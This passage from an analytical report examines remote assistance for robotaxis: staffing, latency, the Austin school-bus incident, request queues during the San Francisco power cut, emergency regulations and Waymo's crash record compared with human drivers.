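Waymo's agent would decide when the car moves and roughly where it goes. This is close to remote driving, although Waymo does not call it that and the agent would have no steering wheel. Tesla's short nudges forwards or backwards are also near the boundary between advice and driving. The distinction is clearest when a person only answers a yes or no question, or steers the car through traffic.

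### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest worked in two cities in the Philippines. Only staff in the United States handled the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions and talking to the police.

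Waymo's cars drove more than 4 million miles a week and gave more than 400,000 rides. Having seventy agents on duty at all times provides 11,760 hours a week, or at most 106 seconds per ride. At an average speed of 20 mph, the cars would spend 200,000 hours a week driving, about 17 times the agents' total. The agents therefore cannot be driving or continuously watching most of the cars. They could still answer several short questions on every ride, so these figures do not show how much the cars depend on them.

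The figures are also old for a company growing this fast. Waymo served six US cities in February and 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A recall in November covered 4,488 vehicles. The company expects its cars to make fewer requests per mile as its software improves, so the number of agents need not grow as quickly as the fleet.

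Companies also differ in how they train and manage these workers. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo retrains its agents every six months and immediately decertifies any who make a mistake. In 2025 it had TÜV SÜD audit the programme against the best practice for remote assistance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and the auditors confirmed that it complied.

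In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's staff were most critical of Waymo's use of overseas workers. They found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad, and the only one where a substantial share of remote staff had no US driver's licence. Waymo requires its workers in the Philippines to have a local licence and trains them in the traffic rules where its cars drive. A US licence is some evidence that a worker knows American traffic rules, but it is a weak test of whether they can interpret an unfamiliar scene on a screen within seconds.

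### Why thinking time matters more than latency

Latency here means the time information takes to travel one way between the car and the worker, not including the time the worker needs to think. The companies gave these figures in their letters and in later correspondence with Markey's office.

| Company | One-way latency |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to worker, 80 ms back |
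| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) |
| Zoox | at worst 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | not given |

These delays can be dangerous for a remote driver. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 2 metres in the 150 milliseconds before its camera image reaches the driver, and another 2 metres before the driver's command gets back. With 250 milliseconds each way, the total is about 7 metres. The driver's reaction time adds to this distance, and the delay affects every steering correction. Markey's office cites 2019 research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a comparable limit for remote assistance.

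An adviser does not have to keep the car in its lane. If an answer takes h seconds of human work, the information behind it is already

d₁ + h + d₂

seconds old when the car receives it, where d₁ and d₂ are the delays in each direction. Suppose h is 8 seconds. The total is 8.3 seconds from a centre in the United States and 8.5 from one abroad. Moving the worker to the United States would shorten the wait by about 2%, whereas a clearer display that saved the worker two seconds would shorten it by almost a quarter.

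Waymo reports only that the average time from a request to the answer is "a matter of seconds". Some waits can be much longer than this average when many cars send requests at once, as they did during a power cut in San Francisco. Waymo also measures how often its agents are correct and how long they take, but its letter gives neither figure.

Markey's office rightly objects that dangerous situations can arise within tenths of a second, so a delayed picture could lead to outdated advice. But even over a perfect connection, the advice is several seconds old because the worker needs time to think, and a pedestrian may have stepped into the road in the meantime. The ADS therefore has to check the scene again before it acts, and the companies say theirs do. Waymo adds that it does not rely on remote staff to avoid collisions.

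If the delay is very long or the connection is lost, the car may get no answer at all. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe in that case, for example by pulling off the freeway.

### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, sent a remote worker a question and received the wrong answer. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts.

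A school bus had stopped to pick up students in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. It was about 7:55 a.m. and daylight, with clear weather and a dry road.

1. The Waymo car, which had nobody on board, was driving in the opposite direction. It was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
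2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, this time in the right eastbound lane.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

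The first four of the five premises behind asking for help held. The car recognised that the scene might be a problem, stopped in time, could wait safely, and got an answer while the question still mattered. The fifth premise failed because following the answer was worse than staying where it was.

The preliminary report does not explain why the agent answered "No" or what the agent could see. Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Outdated images seem an unlikely cause, because the bus's signals were on before the car asked and still on when the car left. A poor camera view, a hurried glance or a misunderstood question could each explain the error. The agent worked in the United States, so keeping all remote staff in the country would not have prevented it.

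### The recall and the incidents after it

Waymo had already recalled its software because of school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault was in a feature meant to stop the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in September 2025 changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while its signals were still active, because the ADS had classified them as blocking the bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions.

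Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, 2025, and decided in December to file a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. The incident on East Oltorf Street happened eight weeks after the update. The fix may have worked as intended there, since the car stopped and asked a remote worker instead of deciding that it was in the way. But the worker's mistake led to the wrong decision, and the update had not addressed mistakes of that kind.

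The problem continued after January. The NTSB has added an incident from March 25 to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the recall had worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The review covers 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update, and counts 19 violations recorded by schools in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

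The number of these incidents that involved a remote worker is not public. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the January incident, and its final reports often take one to two years.

### Could the car have refused?

All seven companies told Markey that their ADS would not follow unsafe advice. His office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The car followed a wrong answer, so its ADS does not reject every illegal manoeuvre. But the case may be weak evidence of how an ADS would handle advice that would send a car straight into an obstacle. The car's path past the bus was apparently clear, so a check for collisions would have found nothing to reject. The danger was that a child might run out from behind the bus, which is why the law requires drivers to wait even when the road looks empty.

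The ADS could have guarded against a wrong answer by treating it as evidence instead of as a fact. Suppose the car's own estimate is that the signals are active with probability 0.9, and that agents answer this question wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16.

A car that drove on would then pass an active school bus about one time in six. To limit this to one time in 10,000, Waymo would need agents who made only about one mistake in 90,000 answers. These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published how its ADS combines an agent's answer with the system's own estimate. The example shows that when a car has good reason to think a bus's signals are on, it should rarely pass the bus on the basis of a single "No".

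A wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait needlessly behind or beside a bus, but a wrong "No" can put a child at risk. The system could therefore accept "Yes" from one agent but ask a second agent to confirm a "No". If each was wrong 2% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.04% of cases. But they might see the same blurred image and make the same mistake, as the members of an ensemble can. The car could also stay stopped for as long as its own cameras detect a stop arm, whatever the agents say. All these safeguards make the wait longer, which matters little beside a school bus but more in a busy junction.

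### Is advice part of driving?

The companies defend remote assistance mainly by saying that the ADS always does the driving. In their view, the remote worker supplies context and the software remains responsible for what the car does with it. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, considers this misleading. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, he argues that what matters is whether the worker's decision can harm someone, even if the worker has no steering wheel.

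Remote workers may have to decide whether a shape on the road is a person, what a hand gesture means, whether the car may cross into the oncoming lane, or whether it is safe to move after a crash. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb.

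Koopman also describes an earlier error, from January 2024, in which a Waymo car drove through a red light after a remote worker gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, presumably while reacting to the car, though nobody reported an injury. As in the Austin case, the remote worker's input concerned traffic signals, and the car could not safely use it without verifying it.

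The companies' reply is partly convincing. A car that can stop safely without help is not in immediate danger if the worker is slow or the connection fails. But this argument is much weaker for wrong advice. If the car is designed to wait when it has no answer, a wrong answer can make it less safe than no answer would.

Markey had also asked the companies to describe any crash or near-miss in which remote assistance played a part. Only Motional answered directly, saying it had had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, and Aurora repeated that its staff only give advice. The two known errors in two years are therefore a minimum, and calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many answers remote workers gave. Remote workers may also prevent far more mistakes than they cause.

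Koopman's larger concern is accountability. If the software is legally the driver but relied on a worker's mistaken advice, blame can be shifted from one to the other. Cost pressure could then lead companies to use poorly trained workers, or even chatbots, for decisions that affect safety. Koopman would hold the manufacturer responsible for accepting bad advice. If the computer cannot handle a situation, Koopman would have a qualified human driver take over completely, either remotely or in the car.

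Holding the manufacturer responsible would let remote assistance continue as it works now and give companies a reason to check answers more carefully. Requiring a full handover would be much more disruptive, because remote driving depends on a fast, reliable connection, and putting a driver in every car would defeat the purpose of a driverless taxi. When a car is stationary and needs only a simple answer, a handover might also be no safer than a well-checked answer.

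### Rules for remote staff

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best practice is voluntary. Zoox does have to meet federal conditions, because NHTSA has exempted its vehicles from some rules. Zoox says in its letter that the exemption expressly allows remote guidance and requires training and reporting.

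California has binding rules, including § 227.38(f) of the state's regulations, which Zoox cites as setting training requirements for remote staff. Nuro reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reviews Nuro's California-based remote assistants and adds them to the company's permits. The DMV updated its regulations on April 28, 2026, and the California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) called the update the most significant change since 2018. Companies must now answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the state's utilities commission, which the update did not change.

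Another California proposal would add requirements for remote assistants, remote drivers and local technicians, with civil penalties for violations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes the proposal, which the committee considered in April 2026.

Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and is preparing a bill, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. His office announced that the bill would set standards for latency and for the location and qualifications of remote staff, and require companies to report on their operations. The error in Austin suggests that the bill should also cover how often workers answer wrongly and how the car checks their answers. Markey's AV Safety Data Act, which he introduced in January 2026, would require companies to report miles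 driven, unplanned stops and injuries.

A draft bill in the House of Representatives would stop states and cities from regulating automated vehicles whose manufacturers have filed a safety case with NHTSA (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe), according to Smart Cities Dive. Depending on the final wording, the bill could override state rules on remote staff before any federal rules exist.

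## Waiting for an answer: safe stops and request queues

A car that asks a remote worker for advice often stops until the answer comes. The safety argument for asking depends on the car being able to wait there safely and on somebody answering in time. Neither condition held in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. A power cut led so many Waymo cars to ask about dark traffic lights that the answers came late, and some of the waiting cars blocked streets.

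### What counts as a safe stop

The California DMV defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The DMV's marked-up draft, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, shows that the older definition was a "low-risk operating condition". The new definition explicitly requires the car to stop but no longer requires the remaining risk to be low. It also covers only the risk of a crash, so a car that stops in front of a fire station could meet it.

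A minimal risk condition can take several forms, and the ones that leave the car in a better place require more driving.

| Form | What the car must still be able to do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping in lane | Brake | Other vehicles hit the car or cannot get past |
| Pulling over | Find a free space and steer into it | The car hits something on the way |
| Leaving the road, for example for a car park or depot | Drive almost normally for several minutes | The original problem causes a crash on the way |

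A car may have to stop in its lane if its steering or main sensors fail. If it only needs a human to answer a question about the scene ahead, its sensors and brakes still work, so it can often avoid stopping there. But it may already be first in line at a junction, with no free kerb to pull over to.

The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the SAE standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. In his view, a system is Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches that condition while it waits for help. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, it is arguably only Level 3, because it depends on a person to resolve the situation.

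### Places where stopping is dangerous

A car stopped on a freeway depends on the drivers behind to notice it. Someone driving at 100 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 106 metres to stop. If the lane carries 1,500 vehicles an hour, about 250 will arrive during a ten-minute wait, and each driver will have to brake or change lanes.

Stopping on a level crossing is worse, because a train cannot steer around the car and may need more than a kilometre to stop. The car should not enter the crossing until there is room on the far side, and if it is already on the tracks, it should clear them even if it is uncertain about the road ahead. California now requires companies to report whether an immobilised car stopped on rail tracks, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*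 (2026).

A car stopped near a fire may be in little danger, but it can keep a fire engine from getting close enough to the building. A stopped car can cause the same problem on a larger scale on an evacuation route. Wise (2026) raises this case in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, on behalf of the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments. San Francisco expects another major earthquake, which could start fires and destroy some of the roads people need to get out. Traffic on the remaining roads would probably be slow, so the risk of a crash with a stopped robotaxi would be low, but the robotaxi could hold up everyone behind it.

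### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Moving out of the way can also do harm. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and stopped, but then started to pull over with the person trapped underneath, dragging them about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise later said in a recall filing that its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car was supposed to get out of traffic after a side impact, which is sensible if it has only scraped another vehicle. The company changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar crash.

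The car pulled over as programmed, but its picture of the situation was wrong. A system falls back on a minimal risk condition after something has gone wrong, which may be when its picture of the scene is least reliable. Always staying put would leave cars in freeway lanes after minor collisions. A remote worker could check the cameras before the car moves, but that helps only if the cameras show the person and the worker answers quickly.

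The California DMV took away Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. General Motors later ended the robotaxi service.

### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

Robotaxis were blocking San Francisco's streets well before the power cut. In January 2023, the county transportation authority told state regulators about unplanned stops that lasted from minutes to hours. That August, Cruise agreed to halve its fleet after its cars had blocked emergency responders and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine.

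According to Wise, firefighters first use hand signals to try to direct a robotaxi that is in the way. If that fails, they contact the company through the car's speaker and microphone. If the company's staff cannot move the car remotely, they may release it for the firefighters to drive away. Each step takes someone away from the emergency. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that the city and Waymo agreed at a March 2026 hearing that companies rely too much on first responders to remove disabled cars.

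The problem extends beyond one city. In a letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Some had blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had driven into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. The agency added that emergency scenes are not rare edge cases. It gave no count, so the letter does not show how often this happens per mile. If cars asked for help more readily, fewer might drive into fire scenes, but more might stop in the way while they wait for an answer.

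Two days later, ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported that a city supervisor was seeking legislation to fine companies whose cars interfere with emergency operations.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's San Francisco customers. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Its lawyers gave state regulators the company's timeline in *Response of Waymo LLC* (Davidson, Stoddard and Vu, 2026), and Wise gave the city's. The table combines the two.

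| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights are dark. Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arrive at the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers take longer. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for a call near 7th Street. A disabled Waymo car blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
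| 5:32 p.m. | Fire crews leave for a fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo car blocks one unit, and at 5:53 a dispatcher is still on hold with the company. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about robotaxis. |

The cars could handle most of the dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day, treating each as a four-way stop. But sometimes a car asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and at dark lights it waited for the answer, which the cars don't do in many other cases.

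Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In over 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The count includes cars held up by traffic as well as those stopped at dark lights. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted.

The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and one employee was on the phone for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Delays had spread from remote advice to the phone line meant for getting cars out of the way. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road.

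These records are incomplete. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. City staff also had more urgent work than recording where robotaxis had stopped. Wise acknowledges that it is hard to separate the cars' effect from the power cut's, but the delayed ambulance is specific and well documented.

Safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. Most of the reports came after the suspension, which stopped new rides but did not free the cars already stuck.

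### Waymo's fix and its cost

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. After December 20, it added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. It also added a way to mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there have more context and send fewer requests.

The drawback is that people check fewer crossings, but this can still be reasonable. Suppose, for example, that 1 traffic light in 1,000 is dark on a normal day, and that a car mistakes 1 in 100 working lights for dark ones, perhaps because of glare. When a light looks dark to the car, it is working about 91% of the time, so a check is very useful. In a blackout where 80% of the lights are dark, only about 0.25% of those that look dark are working.

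But power often returns street by street. If the lights come back on while the region is still marked, the probability that a light that looks dark to a car is actually working rises to 91% again, but the cars still act as if it were 0.25%. A car could then treat a red light as a four-way stop and drive into cross traffic. The safety of the new design therefore depends on how quickly and precisely Waymo updates the map of the blackout. The company has not published how often its cars still request confirmation in a marked region or how well they cross without it.

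### Why requests arrive together

A company that plans staffing from average demand can badly underestimate the worst case, because cars in the same city often have the same problem. A blackout, a flood or a faulty software release can affect hundreds of cars at once. On July 4, 2026, the shared problem was traffic. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked streets in San Francisco.

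In a hypothetical example, 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 requests a minute. In normal service, 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, an average of 50 requests a minute in total. If the cars ask independently, the number of requests in a minute will usually be between about 36 and 64 and will practically never reach 140, so the staff appears far larger than necessary.

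Then the power fails in one city, and 800 cars each also send a request about a dark traffic light every three minutes. This adds about 267 requests a minute, bringing the total to 317. The agents can answer only 140 a minute, so the backlog at first grows by about 177 requests a minute.

The queue does not grow at that rate for long, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose each of the 800 cars asks again three minutes after its last answer, and the rest of the fleet still sends 50 requests a minute. The agents can then give the 800 cars 90 answers a minute, so each car gets one every 800/90 ≈ 8.9 minutes. It drives for three of those minutes and waits for the other 5.9, so about 530 of the 800 cars are stopped at any moment. If the agents take requests in the order they arrive, cars in other cities also wait almost six minutes.

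The change can be sudden. If the 800 cars asked every ten minutes, the total would be 130 requests a minute and the agents could keep up. If they asked every eight minutes, it would be 150 and a queue would form. This may be why Waymo's cars had little trouble during the first hours of the real outage. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said at a city hearing that the scale of the blackout, combined with the system's cautious approach to dark traffic lights, became a challenge as the outage continued into the evening.

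The number of cars that one person can help therefore depends on conditions. Researchers who study people supervising several robots call this number the fan-out. In its simplest form it is

N/I + 1,

where N is how long a robot can work without help and I is how long it takes to help it. In the example, one agent could look after 121 cars in normal service, but only seven of the cars that ask every three minutes. Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell later added waiting time to this formula in work on drones, because robots that need help at the same time have to queue. A ratio such as Waymo's one agent for about 43 cars is therefore neither safe nor unsafe in itself.

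### Losing the connection

The San Francisco power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that several experts suspected this disruption had stopped the cars. Waymo later attributed the delays to the backlog of requests. According to its figures, nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves, which is consistent with a backlog but does not rule out that some cars lost contact.

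Lost connections may have caused a larger failure in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), 80 to 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service lost contact with the company's cloud platform, which triggered a fallback that stopped them where they were, including on ring roads. Other vehicles rear-ended some of them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours.

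FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that the police preliminarily blamed a system fault and found no injuries. A passenger said customer service had blamed the network. Baidu had not published the cause by September, after a partial restart in the city's outskirts, so the lost connection is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

A car that stops in its lane whenever it loses contact will block the road when the network fails. It could instead keep driving until it finds somewhere to park, but it may meet a scene it cannot handle while it has nobody to ask. Driving on is usually the better choice on a fast road, because stopping in a lane is certain to be dangerous and the car is unlikely to meet an unfamiliar scene in the next few minutes.

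A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, would similarly require the system in the car to find a reasonable course of action by itself if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. California requires companies to have a redundant communications network and to describe what the car can do if the connection fails.

### Ways to avoid the queue

Hiring more agents is the simplest remedy. In the example, keeping up would take 159 agents instead of 70, and in normal service they would be busy only about 16% of the time. On-call staff would cost less, but the queue could form before they logged in. Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

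A shared answer takes far less staff time than separate ones, because one person can establish that a district has no power and tell every car there, much as with Waymo's blackout marking. But a mistake affects the whole fleet. If agents are wrong 2% of the time, 267 separate answers contain about five errors on average, whereas a shared answer has a 2% chance of misleading all 267 cars. Several people can check a shared answer before it goes out, which would make it more reliable than most individual ones. It still cannot cover whether a particular junction is clear at that moment.

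Regulators could also limit the number of cars. In the example, the agents have 90 answers a minute to spare, enough for 270 cars that ask every three minutes. That limit would remove about two-thirds of the 800 cars from the area, even on days without a blackout. Koopman and Cummings propose a less drastic version, in which companies need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size and have to show that they can handle large-scale failures.

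Priority rules decide which cars wait. A car blocking an ambulance should get an answer before one stopped at an empty kerb. Smith notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so agents may have to free particular cars first. Smith adds that a poor system for sorting requests can make delays worse than the staff shortage alone would. Priority rules don't increase the number of requests agents can answer, so helping some cars sooner makes others wait longer. If a tenth of the 800 cars always got an immediate reply, the wait for the rest would rise from about six minutes to more than eight. The system also has to identify which cars are in the way, and a car may not detect an ambulance stuck two blocks behind it.

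Finally, a company can suspend service early and park its cars while they can still move. This would probably have helped on December 20, but it takes away transport when people may need it most. The power cut had also disrupted the city's trains.

### Rules for emergencies

California's new rules require a company to tell the DMV how it assigns requests and how it decides how many agents to have available, but they don't limit the number of cars per agent. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies these requirements to commercial services as well as tests. It also requires a safety case covering how the company responds to incidents and tests its response plans.

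California's DMV can also restrict fleet size for safety reasons, and local officials can order cars out of an emergency area. Companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

On San Francisco's behalf, Wise asks the state to go further by requiring emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, and by making companies consult local agencies and test the plans with them. The city also wants to know where cars stop and for how long. The DMV's new reports on immobilised cars would not provide this, because they count a car only if somebody has to retrieve it or drive it. They would omit more than 96% of Waymo's 1,593 stops, however long those stops lasted. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) counts every stop of two minutes or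 more in which a car needs outside help, but companies usually treat these figures as confidential.

Waymo told the commission in January that the outage had raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its current rulemaking. In a separate review of a Waymo application, the commission asked for more information about protecting passengers during disruptions (CPUC, 2026), and Waymo supplied it in May.

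The two-minute rule would probably not have been enough on December 20. At 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., the city sent companies messages to avoid the fire near Grant Avenue, and at 5:43 a Waymo car was still blocking the whole street. A company can pass on an order immediately, but a car stuck behind another robotaxi, or waiting for an overloaded agent, may be unable to follow it.

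## What the road record shows about safety and coverage

A robotaxi fleet's record can help show how safe the whole service is, how much driving the cars do without help, and how often they ask for help when they should. Waymo publishes detailed data on the service's safety. Companies disclose very little about how much their cars drive without help, and most of the evidence on whether cars ask for help when they should comes from cars that drove somewhere they should not have.

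A fleet could have few crashes and still have trouble with unfamiliar situations. Its cars might avoid crashes by constantly asking for help, or they might rarely ask and occasionally drive into closed lanes without hitting anyone.

### Waymo's crash record

The newest comparison, released by Waymo (2026) on September 24, covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo counted its cars' crashes in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, whoever was at fault. It also estimated how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

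| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exact, because that rate comes from billions of miles of driving and chance adds very little uncertainty to it.

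In February 2026, Waymo reported 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles, and in March it reported 92% fewer over 170 million miles (Waymo, 2026). With so few serious crashes, the rise to 95% could easily be due to chance.

The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights this benchmark toward the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there are two crashed vehicles in 200 miles, or one per 100 miles. Counting this as one crash would halve the human rate, so a robotaxi that crashed once in 100 miles would wrongly look twice as dangerous as the human drivers.

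Police never hear about many human crashes, whereas Waymo must report even minor ones to NHTSA. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes for its cars would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those two comparisons probably understate its advantage.

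The serious-injury figure is less certain than its interval suggests. It depends on police reports, and Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If three such crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it compares Waymo with the traffic around it, an easier standard than a sober driver in a new car. The age of the cars seems to explain little of Waymo's advantage. In a study of 25 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than those for cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

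Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies by city. It is 90% in San Francisco, where human-driven vehicles are involved in injury crashes 6.71 times per million miles, but 65% in Los Angeles, where the human rate is only 2.49. The overall figure is therefore a poor forecast for a new city with safer roads. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also note the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

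TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers. The study compared about 50 million miles of Waymo's driving with human driving and also found a large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's service has far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the surface streets where it operates.

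### What the comparison leaves out

The crash figures reflect the combined performance of the car, its software and its remote staff. To isolate the effect of asking for help, Waymo would need a second fleet running the same software on the same streets, with nobody to answer its requests. The company credits remote assistance with helping it expand safely, but has not published an estimate of how many crashes this assistance prevents.

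Waymo's cars were in 183 injury crashes, but the published comparison doesn't show how many they would have been in without remote staff. For example, if they would have been in 190, asking for help prevented about 4% of injury crashes, and if they would have been in 600, it prevented about 70%.

Asking may also cause some crashes, because a car that stops in its lane to wait for an answer is easy to hit from behind. Of the 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions with another vehicle. These were 48% below the human benchmark, the smallest reduction among the crash types for which Waymo gives injury figures. Waymo's totals include crashes in which the car was waiting for help, but Waymo does not report how many there were. Many of the 88 cars were probably just stopping in ordinary traffic.

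The comparison with human drivers leaves out some harms. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers omit such vehicles too. If a moped rider fell while avoiding a robotaxi, the crash would therefore not count. Nor would it count if a robotaxi blocked an ambulance, as happened during the San Francisco power cut, or illegally passed a school bus, as happened in Austin.

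The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a reliable result. The closed-lane incidents of 2026 all happened on freeways, so they could not have affected the comparison.

### Deaths and the rule of three

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically reliable one. A simple calculation shows how far a fleet has to drive. If its true rate is r deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance of having none in n miles is

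e^(−rn).

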